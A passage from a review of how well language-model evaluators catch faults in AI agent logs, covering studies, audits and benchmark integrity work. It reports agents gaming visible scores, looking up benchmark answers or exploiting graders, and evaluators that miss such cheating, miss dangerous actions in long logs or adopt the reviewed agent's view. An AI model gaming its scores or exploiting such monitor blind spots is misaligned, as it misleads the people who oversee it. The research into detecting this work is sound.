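| DeepSeek R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 | not tested |

The sample contained about 95 false successes and 105 real ones, so each AUC has a margin of error of roughly ±0.08. Most of the differences between prompts could therefore be due to chance. Every evaluator had an AUC below 0.65, even when given the full task specification, which stated what the agent should have achieved.

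Advani attributes the errors to confident language. In failed sessions, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 gave completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure. Removing the agent's closing message addresses this directly, but it raised the AUC by at most 0.08.

A small classifier trained on labeled logs was a more effective remedy. It uses only the presence or absence of words and word pairs, and it reached an AUC of about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. Combining it with the best evaluator raised the AUC only from 0.834 to 0.855.

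Advani also reports that, when each method flags 10% of sessions, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the evaluator 13%. That comparison is misleading because the published precision figures imply that the two methods were scored on samples with different proportions of false successes. False successes made up nearly half of the evaluator's sample, so flagging 10% of it could have found at most about 21% of them. The AUC is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on that proportion.

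The classifier also performs worse on subjects it wasn't trained on. When Advani trained it on airline sessions and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUC fell to about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each class from the new subject raised the AUC to between 0.79 and 0.83. A team auditing a store would therefore need some labeled sessions of its own.

### Stronger models and different prompts

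*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) compared a weaker and a stronger evaluator on identical logs. An agent had to match orders with delivery records. It could see a score based on the share of orders it had marked complete, and could raise that score by dropping unfinished orders or marking them complete without evidence. Honest mistakes could also make the score overstate the agent's real progress. Kezendirane replayed every session to establish whether the agent had gamed the score or made honest mistakes.

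The 60 sessions included 14 with cheating attempts and 35 honest failures. One prompt instructed the evaluator to count only the two named forms of cheating. The other had separate questions about whether the task was complete and whether the agent had manipulated the score, and it defined manipulation by its effect. The AUC compares cheating attempts with the 29 honest failures in which the score exceeded real progress.

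| Evaluator | Prompt | Cheating attempts flagged | Honest failures flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Named actions | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Effect on score | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Named actions | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Effect on score | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.80 |

Changing the prompt mostly changed how often Llama flagged sessions and didn't make it much better at distinguishing cheating from failure. Gemini distinguished them better under either prompt. With only 14 attempts, though, the 95% interval for Gemini's AUC of 0.80 is wide, from 0.66 to 0.93.

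Gemini was also better at the tasks themselves, completing 9 of 10 unmodified tasks compared with 2 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama had also produced the sessions, so replacing it with Gemini changed both the evaluator's capability and whether it was the same model as the agent.

#### Adding a summary of state changes

In the results above, the evaluators also received a list of what each action had changed, which a program had extracted from the log. The list nearly revealed the answer, but it did not improve their judgment. With the named-actions prompt, Llama flagged 13 cheating attempts instead of 10, but its false alarms rose from 10 to 20. Gemini found fewer attempts with the list than without it, 6 instead of 10 under one prompt and 9 instead of 11 under the other. In AgentRewardBench, GPT-4o mini's recall for loops also fell when the model received the final page.

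A program that applied two fixed rules to the same information flagged all 14 attempts and one honest failure. The rules closely follow the definitions Kezendirane used to label the sessions, which makes this result less impressive. Combining Gemini's verdict with the rules also caught all 14 attempts, with one false alarm. When a program can compare an action with a record, it is safer to give the evaluator the result of that comparison than to give it more data to interpret.

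#### Faults that the prompt does not name

Kezendirane also tested a third form of cheating that neither the prompts nor the rules mentioned. Gemini flagged none of the first 5 scripted examples or the 25 new ones, although it usually described the agent's actions correctly. It did no better with the prompt that defined manipulation by its effect.

With the full log and the named-actions prompt, Llama flagged all 25 new examples and none of 25 similar honest sessions. But its explanations described actions that had not occurred, so a person who looked only at the flags would have thought it reliable.

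If an audit prompt names only SimGym's three faults, the auditing model could likewise miss others, such as an agent's mistaken belief that a product is sold out.

### Evaluators with different standards

Two capable models can apply the same instructions differently. *Iterating Toward Better Search* (Duraj, Yetukuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation built at eBay in which one agent plays a buyer and talks to a shopping assistant. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rated the conversations from 1 to 5 on four measures, using identical prompts. In 29.8% of conversations, their ratings differed by two points or more.

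Gemini and Claude disagreed most about how helpful the assistant's messages were. Gemini gave the top rating to 74% of conversations and Claude to 6%. According to Duraj and colleagues, Gemini gave high ratings for clear and informative explanations, whereas Claude's ratings depended on whether the explanations led to something concrete, such as the buyer putting a product in the cart. Their helpfulness ratings matched exactly in 13% of conversations, compared with 57–60% for ratings of whether the buyer succeeded and whether the assistant understood the buyer's intent.

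The researchers read more than 200 conversations and found the ratings consistent with their own impressions. They did not determine which evaluator's ratings are closer to real shoppers' opinions.

The two evaluators' scores differed by about half a point on average. The difference between the two versions of the assistant was smaller, about a tenth of a point in Gemini's scores and a hundredth in Claude's, though both evaluators rated the same version better. A constant difference in strictness largely cancels out if one evaluator reviews both arms of a test, but changing evaluators between arms could easily outweigh the effect of the theme.

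These were ratings, which leave more room for different standards than a yes-or-no question about a defined fault. Even with a yes-or-no question, evaluators may differ on how much repetition makes a loop or how expensive a shoe must be to contradict a price-conscious persona. Running a second evaluator on a sample shows how much the flags depend on such choices, but not which evaluator is right.

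### Self-preference

Gemini might have given higher scores than Claude because of self-preference, a tendency to favor text from the same model or model family. The buyer and most of the assistants also ran on Gemini models. The eBay study allows a rough check, because the team also ran 200 conversations with Llama 3.3 as the assistant's model. If Gemini favored its own family, switching to Llama should have lowered Gemini's scores more than Claude's. Averaged over the four measures, the Llama version scored 0.26 points lower with both evaluators. This is evidence against favoritism towards the assistant, but it doesn't rule out favoritism towards the buyer, which still ran on Gemini.

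*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other experiments that found self-preference in ratings of answers. Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 can recognize its own text, and linked this ability to a preference for that text. Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to models giving higher scores to text they find predictable, as their own text usually is. In 2025, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found a similar preference for text from related models, and Chen and colleagues found that self-preference caused errors mostly when the evaluator's own answer was wrong.

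An evaluator that favors its own answers when rating them will not necessarily overlook a loop in a session from its own model family. Much of a session log is page content and short actions, and only the stated reasoning is the agent's own prose.

#### Reviewing one's own actions

In an experiment closer to fault-finding, Khullar and colleagues had models write corrections to software and then rate whether those corrections were right. The software's tests determined which corrections worked. When the correction was presented in a new conversation as coming from the user, the ratings separated working corrections from faulty ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the model rated a correction it had written in its previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the correction in the same response.

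Telling the model that it had written the correction had little effect on the bias. The bias depended on where the correction appeared in the conversation and whether the model had actually produced it. When another model's work appeared in the same position, the AUC stayed at 0.99. Letting the model reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

The experiment supports using a new conversation or a different model, since each avoided nearly all of the loss. An audit already uses the first remedy if it sends finished logs to an evaluator in a new conversation, but not if it asks a simulated shopper at the end of its session whether it got stuck.

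The corrections were single pieces of work, so this is still not a test on whole sessions. In AgentRewardBench, four of the evaluators run on the same models as the agents, and experts have labeled the loops. A researcher could use it to test whether each of these evaluators misses more loops in sessions from its own model.

In a simulated A/B test, both arms normally use the same agent model, so self-preference would reduce the number of flags in both. If one theme caused more faults, the evaluator would miss more faulty sessions in that arm, and the effect would not cancel out.

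### Correlated errors

Replacing the evaluator with a model from another family can reduce self-preference, but both models may still make the same mistakes. Evaluators have correlated errors when one is more likely to misjudge a session that another misjudges. This can happen regardless of which agent produced the session. For example, several unrelated models might treat "click completed" in a log as proof that the product is in the cart.

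*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models. Choosing two strong evaluators may therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones more alike.

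Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated what this means for a panel of evaluators. Across ten evaluators, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21. If *n* evaluators have an average error correlation of *ρ*, the usual formula for the equivalent number of independent evaluators is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5,

which matches the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of evaluators would be worth fewer than five independent ones, because the formula approaches 1/*ρ* ≈ 4.8.

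The correlation was stronger among the most accurate evaluators, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only when the analysis ignored shared errors.

Using a different kind of evaluator may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of automated judge, and found that their errors were also correlated. Passing cases from one kind to the other brought only small gains. Some of these shared errors may come from disagreement among the human raters, since every evaluator appears wrong when the reference label is doubtful.

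These studies mostly concern answers and ratings. Advani's results are the closest evidence of shared errors in fault-finding, because GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 come from three companies and all gave credit for the same confident language. But Advani does not report how often the models were wrong about the same sessions, so it is unclear how much a vote between them would have helped.

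A team that uses several evaluators can measure the correlation on a sample of sessions with trusted labels. Hossain and colleagues recommend using such a sample to choose the voting method before applying it to new data. A stock record is likely to help more than another evaluator with out-of-stock attempts, because the record does not depend on how a model reads the log.

### Circularity

An evaluator can also become less informative if a team repeatedly adjusts its simulated shoppers until the evaluator flags fewer sessions. The team may end up with shoppers whose faults the evaluator misses, and the number of flags then falls faster than the number of faulty sessions. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, call this circularity.

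A demonstration with search engines used Umbrela, a language-model evaluator that judges how relevant a document is to a query. Umbrela reordered the results of systems from a 2024 search competition. Human assessors judged the new order to be better, so the evaluator was useful as part of the search system.

When Umbrela also scored the reordered results, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, but their scores based on human assessments were between 0.68 and 0.72. Umbrela and the human assessors disagreed about which of two systems was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the share before the reordering.

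Nobody has run the equivalent experiment with simulated shoppers, but the same risk arises if one evaluator both stops faulty sessions as they happen and audits the finished logs, because both checks would miss the faults it cannot detect.

Dietz and colleagues recommend reserving a model family for evaluation, or taking a majority vote among models unrelated to the system under test. They did not test how much either helps. Human judgments of the same results showed that Umbrela's scores were inflated. In an audit, labels not used to develop the shoppers would provide the same check.

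### Repeated runs and long logs

Running the same evaluator several times reduces random variation but does not correct a consistent mistake. In the BenchShield test, the majority vote of three attempts was about 36% accurate, no better than a single attempt (36.4%).

An auditor could raise recall by flagging a session if any of several runs flags it, instead of taking a vote, but would also collect the false alarms from every run. Combining runs helped in another part of BenchShield, which searches a benchmark's files for ways to cheat. On one set of tasks, a single search found 66% of the known complete routes on average, and five searches combined found 77%.

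A model may give different verdicts on the same log even when its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, is set to zero. Duraj and colleagues note that small differences in the hardware's arithmetic can change the output. There is little evidence on how often an evaluator's verdict on the same log changes, apart from checks in some audits of deployed agents.

Showing the evaluator several logs together may help more than repeating the question. According to Kezendirane's review of related work, Deshpande and colleagues found in 2026 that comparing contrasting logs raised the best model's detection of cheating in code from 45% to 63%. An auditor could try this with sessions that share a persona and intent, though nobody appears to have done so.

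Evaluators can also be less accurate on longer logs. Kezendirane cites an experiment by Martin and Roger in which leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless activity. A twelve-step shopping session is usually much shorter, unless the log includes very long pages.

Shortening the log to save money may make the evaluator less reliable. In an early version of Park and Choi's experiment, the system cut off part of the evaluator's input, and 17% of accepted edits on the task with visible requirements achieved nothing. The figure fell to zero after Park and Choi restored the full text and added the comparison with the previous version and the history of verdicts. The sample was small and several things changed at once, so the missing text may not explain the whole difference. An audit should at least record whether the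 evaluator received the complete log, because a missing section could contain the only evidence of a fault.

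## Audits of deployed agents and public benchmarks

A fault can go unreported even when the evaluator describes it correctly, for example because the answer form has no category for it or because no later step uses the form. Audits of working systems can reveal these omissions, but experiments that score only the evaluator's answers cannot. The audits also tend to cover more logs than the experiments, with fewer human labels to check the results against.

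### A food-ordering agent

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies a chat agent that takes orders for food and drink brands in Southeast Asia. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart, answers questions about products, and is supposed to place an order only after the customer explicitly confirms it. The brand in the study is a Singapore coffee company whose customers write in English and Mandarin. All three authors work at Lumivate, which appears to have developed the agent. They could therefore inspect the agent's code and internal logs, but they were evaluating their own company's system.

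The agent is in commercial use, but the conversations were tests. For each conversation, which the paper calls a round, a program chose a scenario (such as a large group order or a cancellation), a language, and a length of five to nine customer turns.

A language model, which the paper does not name, judged every round. It gave a pass or a fail, with a reason, in each of three categories: intent, brand voice (whether the agent's tone suited the brand) and personalization. It could also write a free-text note about a suspected bug. A separate release gate determined whether the round passed overall.

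#### What people found and the system missed

An analyst read the full conversations, including the agent's tool calls, and counted a problem as a pattern only if it recurred across rounds, scenarios or languages. The analyst found nine patterns in one batch of 31 rounds, and the automated system had caught two of them (22%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 55%). In another batch, of 100 rounds, the human review confirmed 23 defects. The release gate had passed every round, so it caught none of the 23 (interval 0% to 14%).

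Zhang, Wang and Lei attribute both results to the gate, but their round numbers make this doubtful. The smaller batch covers rounds 166 to 196 and the larger one covers rounds 166 to 265, so the larger batch seems to contain the smaller. If the gate passed all 100 rounds, it cannot have caught two patterns in the first 31. The two patterns more likely came from a ledger in which the system records any round that fails in one of the three categories. In that case, the two results measure different parts of the system. The results also aren't independent evidence, because the batches overlap.

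After fixes to the agent, a third batch of 160 rounds had a stricter review. Reviewers proposed 147 faults and a verifier tried to refute them, confirming 85 and explicitly rejecting 22. The paper describes the verifier as "prompted" to refute each finding, so language models may have done part of the review.

#### Noticing, classifying and acting

The logs of 220 rounds show what happened to the evaluator's observations. It wrote a suspected-bug note in 125 of them (57%). The researchers used a keyword search to sort the notes by subject:

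| Subject of the note | Notes | Filed under brand voice | Rounds failed by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order confirmation | 105 | 104 | 0 |
| Cart contents | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Tone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Product knowledge and tools | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 0 |

The system acted on none of these notes because its gate was coded to fail a round only if the agent crashed, returned no response, or broke a fixed rule that applied to a single turn. The gate never read the evaluator's scores or notes. In an earlier set of 381 rounds, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had returned no response. It passed all 144 rounds in which the agent responded and the evaluator wrote a note.

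The evaluator also misclassified 113 of its 114 notes about confirmation or the cart, filing them under brand voice. None of its three categories fit these notes, and brand voice was the loosest. The keyword search may have sorted some notes wrongly, but the result is too one-sided for this to matter much. Of the 30 patterns that reviewers confirmed across all batches, 15 concerned cart state, confirmation, safety, or recovery from a misunderstanding, none of which had a category.

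It is less clear how often the evaluator failed to notice a fault at all. Zhang, Wang and Lei argue that it usually noticed, because so many notes describe the right kinds of defect. But they do not report whether the individual notes were correct, and another of their results suggests that many were not. Two people independently read 80 rounds without seeing the evaluator's output. One found a defect in 15 rounds and the other in 9, including 8 that both identified, so at least one reader found a defect in 16 rounds, or 20%.

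If those 80 rounds are typical of the 220, about two-thirds of the evaluator's notes concern rounds that neither reader considered defective. The readers probably missed some defects, but the gap is large. Zhang, Wang and Lei recommend failing a round when the evaluator notes a suspected bug. With the current evaluator, that would fail more than half of all rounds, perhaps many of them without good reason.

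#### Faults that span several turns

The paper also argues that the evaluator is worst at detecting faults that depend on more than one turn. In one example, a customer asks for the total for a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine, and then writes "just confirm my order". To judge the agent's reply, the evaluator has to identify from the earlier turns which offer the customer is accepting. By contrast, it can detect a reply in the wrong language from a single message.

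This argument is plausible but has little support. The paper rates how well the judge catches each type of fault on a scale from "medium" to almost none, but gives no counts. It rates confirmation faults "very low", even though 105 of the evaluator's notes were about confirmation. The ratings therefore seem to describe which faults the system recorded as failures, rather than which the model noticed.

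Zhang, Wang and Lei propose showing the evaluator the cart before and after each turn, and adding the missing categories. They have not tested either change. They predict that new categories would correct the labels but would do little to help the evaluator detect faults that can only be found by comparing turns.

#### How far the results apply

The percentages are a poor guide to other systems. They come from one agent, one brand and one evaluator, and a single analyst supplied the labels for the 0 of 23 result. The test scenarios also over-represent the long, complicated orders on which the evaluator was expected to do badly.

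With an added "other fault" category and a free-text description, an evaluator like SimGym's could record problems outside its three named faults, though someone would have to read the descriptions. Tracing each flag to the calculation it is supposed to affect would also help, since Castelo and colleagues do not explain that step.

### A business-analysis agent

Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, audited conversations between real users and SharpInsight, an agent their own team operates. SharpInsight answers business questions in Chinese and writes long reports. They first removed the 16.1% of turns that came from an internal test account or from clicks on suggested prompts, which left 8,537 turns in 4,393 sessions with 1,136 users.

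The audit used fixed rules to check all of these sessions for technical failures. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 then independently read the same 107 sessions, deliberately chosen to over-represent difficult ones. At least one check flagged 55 of the 107, but the rules for technical failures flagged only 6. Monitoring only for technical failures would therefore have missed most of the flagged sessions.

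#### Deriving the verdict from small observations

Ren and Ahn separate observations from verdicts, much as Luo and Gao do at Meta. The model answers small factual questions, such as whether the user sent the same request again or gave up. The paper calls these answers atomic data. Fixed rules then combine them into one of four outcomes:

- Blocked: the user abandoned the session or showed frustration.
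- Struggled: the user was not blocked but had to recover from a problem at least once, for example by repeating a request.
- Censored: the session had only one turn and no sign of trouble, so the outcome is unknown.
- Smooth: none of the above.

Opus and Sonnet agreed on these derived outcomes with a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.63 when they chose an outcome directly. Part of the improvement is probably mechanical, because the rules classified 46 of the 107 sessions as censored, and the models cannot disagree about whether a session has one turn.

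The audit's selection of questions also favors agreement, because it drops any question on which the models' kappa is below 0.60. Two of the questions behind the outcomes passed only after rounding, at 0.599 and 0.596. The models agreed very well on whether a user had repeated a request word for word (kappa 0.93) but poorly on whether the agent had overclaimed (0.21), which Opus reported 53 times and Sonnet 15 times. This fits the earlier evidence that evaluators judge concrete events more easily.

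Both models also come from Anthropic, so they may share errors. Ren and Ahn acknowledge that agreement does not establish correctness and say the next step is a set of human labels. Their comparison supports asking small, concrete questions to get consistent verdicts, but it does not show that those verdicts are more accurate.

#### What the rules' precision and recall mean

The rules for execution faults had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.33. These figures resemble those from AgentRewardBench, but they were measured against a different reference. Ren and Ahn had no human labels, so they scored the rules against the atomic data, which apparently means the models' answers.

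The precision therefore means that the models confirmed every fault the rules found, and the recall means that the rules found a third of the faults the models reported in the atomic data. The rules' true recall is higher if some of the reported faults did not exist, and lower if the rules and the models missed the same faults. The paper does not give the number of faults used to calculate either figure.

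A rule that detects repeated requests had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.46 on SharpInsight. On 60 public conversations with a general-purpose assistant, its precision fell to 0.75 and its recall to 0.21. A keyword rule searched for the Chinese word for "human", but 87% of its matches were references to AI because the word is also the first half of the term for "artificial intelligence".

#### An evaluator that saw 6% of the text

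To save money, the first version of the audit gave the evaluator only the beginning and end of long answers. Ren and Ahn later found that the evaluator had received a median of about 6% of the text of the agent's long reports. When they had it read 20 reports in full, the share it judged free of contradictions fell from 90% to 5%.

No person checked whether the contradictions were real, and a model may find more trivial conflicts in a longer text. This is still stronger evidence against shortening logs than Park and Choi's small experiment, because the reports were the same and the change was large.

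#### The 4.5% false-alarm rate

Ren and Ahn also built a gate that compares a new version of the agent with the old one on seven metrics, such as the failure rate and response time. To measure its false alarms, they split the users at random into two halves 4,000 times. Both halves had used the same agent, so any difference the gate reported was a false alarm.

A test that treated every turn as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of splits, because a few heavy users contributed many similar turns. The team then treated each user as one unit and set the thresholds using half of the splits. On the other half, at least one of the seven metrics raised a false alarm in 4.5% of splits.

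This rate is the share of comparisons between identical versions in which the gate reported a difference, not the share of sound sessions that an evaluator wrongly flags. It provides almost no evidence about language-model evaluators, because the seven metrics come from fixed rules and the gate leaves out the model's judgments of answer quality.

Because the gate is conservative, it can also miss some problems. Ren and Ahn inserted artificial defects into one half of the data to measure how large a problem had to be for the gate to detect it 80% of the time. The failure rate had to rise by only 3.2 percentage points, but the share of repeated requests had to rise by 18.1 points. They have not yet used the gate on a real release.

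A team running simulated A/B tests could do a similar check by sending agents to the same theme in both arms. If the evaluator often flagged significantly more sessions in one arm, the team would know its test for differences was too sensitive.

### Public benchmarks

Organizations that run public benchmarks have a problem similar to SimGym's. They reduce thousands of logs to a few scores, and an agent's score can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the ability being measured.

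#### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 agent sessions across nine models and nine benchmarks. They reviewed logs with Docent, a tool from the research organization Transluce that applies written criteria to large numbers of transcripts. OpenAI's GPT-5 evaluated 2,184 of the sessions, about a tenth, from benchmarks on web research, scientific programming, reproducing published research, and airline customer service.

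The most consequential discovery in the log review was that the few worked examples given to the official agent for τ-bench's airline benchmark included tasks from the test. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on the affected runs, and they excluded all of that agent's results. Final scores would not have revealed the leak, because an agent can score well either by solving a task or by having seen it before.

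GPT-5 also found eight cases in which web-browsing agents came across a benchmark's answers online. In some of these cases, the agent noticed the answer and continued without using it. Exposure to an answer therefore does not prove that the agent's score was inflated, and someone has to read the rest of the log to find out whether the agent used the answer.

On AssistantBench, where agents research questions on the web, GPT-5 checked for a fault close to the definition of a loop: two or more failed attempts in a row at the same navigation step without a change of approach. For example, one agent tried to close a pop-up three times with the same click. GPT-5 flagged this fault in 32% of failed sessions and 25% of successful ones. As in Chen and colleagues' puzzles, the fault was more common in failures, but many agents recovered from it.

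Another criterion showed a much larger contrast between failed and successful sessions because of how it was defined. GPT-5 flagged barriers such as browser crashes in 56% of failed AssistantBench sessions and 2% of successful ones. The criterion applied only to sessions without a final answer, which could hardly count as successes. An audit of simulated shoppers would create the same artificial contrast if it defined a fault partly by whether the agent left without buying.

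To confirm the flags, people read samples of the flagged sessions for three of the criteria:

| Benchmark | Criterion | Flagged sessions read | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Violated instructions | 49 | 87% |
| CORE-Bench | Verified its results | 31 | 100% |
| τ-bench | Violated instructions | 36 | 94% |

These results are good, especially for the two criteria about instructions, which resemble an intent mismatch. For the AssistantBench criterion, Claude Sonnet 4 also agreed with GPT-5 at a kappa of 0.82. But the repeated-navigation criterion was not among the three criteria. Kapoor and colleagues measured only precision because, they say, false negatives are much harder to find in long, complex logs. The shares above could therefore be too low if GPT-5 missed faults, or too high if it raised false alarms.

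Human review continued to change results after the paper. According to the website of Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on CORE-Bench with a different agent program, "especially after fixing a few grading errors via manual scoring". The team then declared the benchmark solved. A review that looked only for mistakes by the agent could have missed these grading errors.

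#### A government audit

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an audit of its own evaluation logs in December 2025. CAISI looked for two forms of cheating. In solution contamination, an agent finds information that gives away the answer. In grader gaming, an agent exploits a gap in the automatic scoring without doing the task as intended. CAISI can count behavior as cheating even if it breaks no explicit rule.

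Several models review each log. They receive the full transcript, the original score and information about the intended solution. Each returns a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers. The tool combines the reviewers' scores, and CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the agent must find a hidden string, the audit found three cases for GPT-5 and one for o3 in which the agent solved a challenge by looking up the answer or a walkthrough online. This happened in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs. If the four cases make up the full 0.3%, the audit covered roughly 1,100 to 1,600 of these logs. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, the share was at least 0.1%. Some of those agents looked up or installed later versions of the code that already contained the repair.

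Shares this small would barely change an average score, but all the Cybench cases came from two of the tested models, both from OpenAI. Faults that are rare overall can also be concentrated in one arm of an A/B test. In SimGym, only 10–20% of agents had different outcomes under the two themes, so even a few faulty sessions could matter if most were in the same arm.

CAISI reports that reviewers spotted shortcuts more reliably when they had information about the intended solution. But in Kezendirane's experiment, a list of state changes did not improve the evaluators' judgment. A reference solution shows the reviewer what honest work looks like, while a list of state changes adds more facts about what the agent did. In an audit of simulated shoppers, sound sessions with the same intent might serve as the reference solution.

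#### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, and the agents can use the internet, where some solutions are public. Its *Leaderboard Integrity Update* announced that an agent would judge every successful trial a team submits. Teams can contest the judge's findings, and the maintainers plan to publish the judge so that teams can check their trials before submitting them.

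Letting teams contest findings is an easy way to expose false alarms, because a team that loses points has a reason to object, but it doesn't expose cheating that the judge misses. The review also leaves out failed trials, which makes sense if the only concern is undeserved success. An auditor who read only the simulated sessions that ended with a product in the cart would find mistaken purchases, but not the loops that prevented a purchase.

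In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited the benchmark's tasks with automated checks and a language-model judge. They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, such as overly restrictive instructions or environments that had changed since release. After they repaired the tasks, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.958, so the agents' ranking hardly changed.

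The audit changed the level of the metric substantially but had little effect on the comparison between agents. The defects apparently affected most agents in similar ways, so a fault that only one theme in an A/B test triggers could still distort the comparison.

The maintainers also rely on people outside the project. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed eight tasks, including two whose solutions had become public, and repaired 19 others after users reported problems or leaderboard runs revealed them. CAISI notes that users of SWE-bench Verified discovered agents reading a project's version history to find out how its code would later change.

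### Faults that the audits missed

Kapoor and colleagues calculated precision only from flagged sessions, so their figures do not measure what fraction of all violations GPT-5 found. CAISI presents its shares as lower bounds. Of the audits described here, only the food-ordering study compares an automated system with a full human review, and it also has the lowest recall.

*Hugging Face incident hypothesis* quotes METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, as reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose log it was reviewing. The faults that such an evaluator misses will mostly be ones the agent explains away, so they are unlikely to be a random sample.

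Reading a random sample of unflagged logs puts a limit on the number of missed faults. If a share *p* of the unflagged sessions is faulty, the chance of finding no fault in *n* of them is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Someone who reads 100 unflagged logs and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the unflagged sessions are faulty. In a simulation with 525 unflagged sessions, up to about 16 could still be faulty.

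The calculation assumes that the reader recognizes every fault, but Zhang, Wang and Lei's two annotators did not. The one who marked nine rounds as defective had missed seven of the other's 15. A second reader makes it possible to estimate what both overlooked. If the readers work independently, the total number of defective rounds is roughly the product of their counts divided by the overlap:

15 × 9 / 8 ≈ 17.

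Together they had found 16, so this estimate suggests they missed only about one. The true number could be higher, because when one reader misses a subtle defect, the other is more likely to miss it too.

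## How flagged sessions should enter the result

Once an evaluator has flagged some sessions, the analyst can leave them in the add-to-cart rate, exclude them, count them as sessions without a purchase, or run them again. The choice can change which theme has the best rate, because a faulty session may be more or less likely than a sound one to end with a product in the cart.

### How faults move the add-to-cart rate

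Let *f* be the share of an arm's sessions that are faulty, *g* the add-to-cart rate of its sound sessions, and *b* the add-to-cart rate of its faulty ones. The rate for the whole arm is

*r* = (1 − *f*)*g* + *fb*.

Suppose a new theme makes no difference to sound sessions, so *g* is 10% in both arms. Faulty sessions end with a product in the cart half the time, perhaps because agents told only to browse lose track of their instructions. If 5% of control sessions and 15% of treatment sessions are faulty, the rates are

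control: 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 50% = 12%

treatment: 0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 50% = 16%.

The test shows a gain of four percentage points, and all of it is spurious. More generally, with subscript 0 for control and 1 for treatment, the difference between the arms is

*r*₁ − *r*₀ = (1 − *f*₁)(*g*₁ − *g*₀) + *f*₁(*b*₁ − *b*₀) + (*f*₁ − *f*₀)(*b*₀ − *g*₀).

The term with *g*₁ − *g*₀ is the theme's effect on sound sessions, reduced by the share of faulty ones. The term with *b*₁ − *b*₀ is nonzero if faulty sessions convert at different rates under the two themes. The last term produced the four points in the example, since (15% − 5%) × (50% − 10%) = 4 points.

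Equal fault rates make the last term zero, but they still shrink the measured effect. Suppose 20% of sessions in both arms end in a loop before the agent can buy anything, and the new theme raises the purchase rate among the other sessions from 10% to 12%. The measured rates are then 8% and 9.6%, so the effect is measured as 1.6 percentage points instead of 2, and detecting it takes about 1.3 times as many sessions.

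#### What an imperfect evaluator leaves behind

Excluding flagged sessions removes only the faults that the evaluator found. If its recall is *R* and it raises no false alarms, the faulty share of the remaining sessions is

*f*(1 − *R*) / (1 − *fR*).

With a recall of 50%, this share is 2.6% in the control arm and 8.1% in the treatment arm. The add-to-cart rates become 11.0% and 13.2%, so about 2.2 points of the spurious gain remain. With the recall and specificity that GPT-4o achieved for loops in AgentRewardBench, only about 0.2 points would remain. However, the analyst would discard 30% of control sessions and 37% of treatment sessions, and most of the discarded sessions would be valid.

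Those false flags are fairly harmless if they are equally common in sessions with and without a purchase. They distort the result more when the evaluator mistakes persuasion for a fault. Suppose each arm has 1,000 sound sessions, with 100 purchases in control and 120 in treatment, and the 20 extra purchases come from browsing agents persuaded by clearer photographs. If the evaluator flags those 20 sessions as intent mismatches, excluding them leaves 100 purchases in 980 treatment sessions, or 10.2%, and reduces the measured gain from 2 percentage points to 0.2.

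### Why exclusion can bias the comparison

Excluding flagged sessions can bias the comparison between the two arms, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes. Random assignment gives the arms similar agents at the start, but a flag depends on what happened afterward, including how the agent reacted to the theme. The agents that remain after exclusion may therefore differ between the arms.

Social scientists have the same problem with manipulation checks, questions that test whether a participant took in the material in an experiment. Researchers often drop the people who fail. *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) confirmed the practice in 59 articles and 36 dissertations, and showed that it can bias the estimated effect in either direction by an unknown amount.

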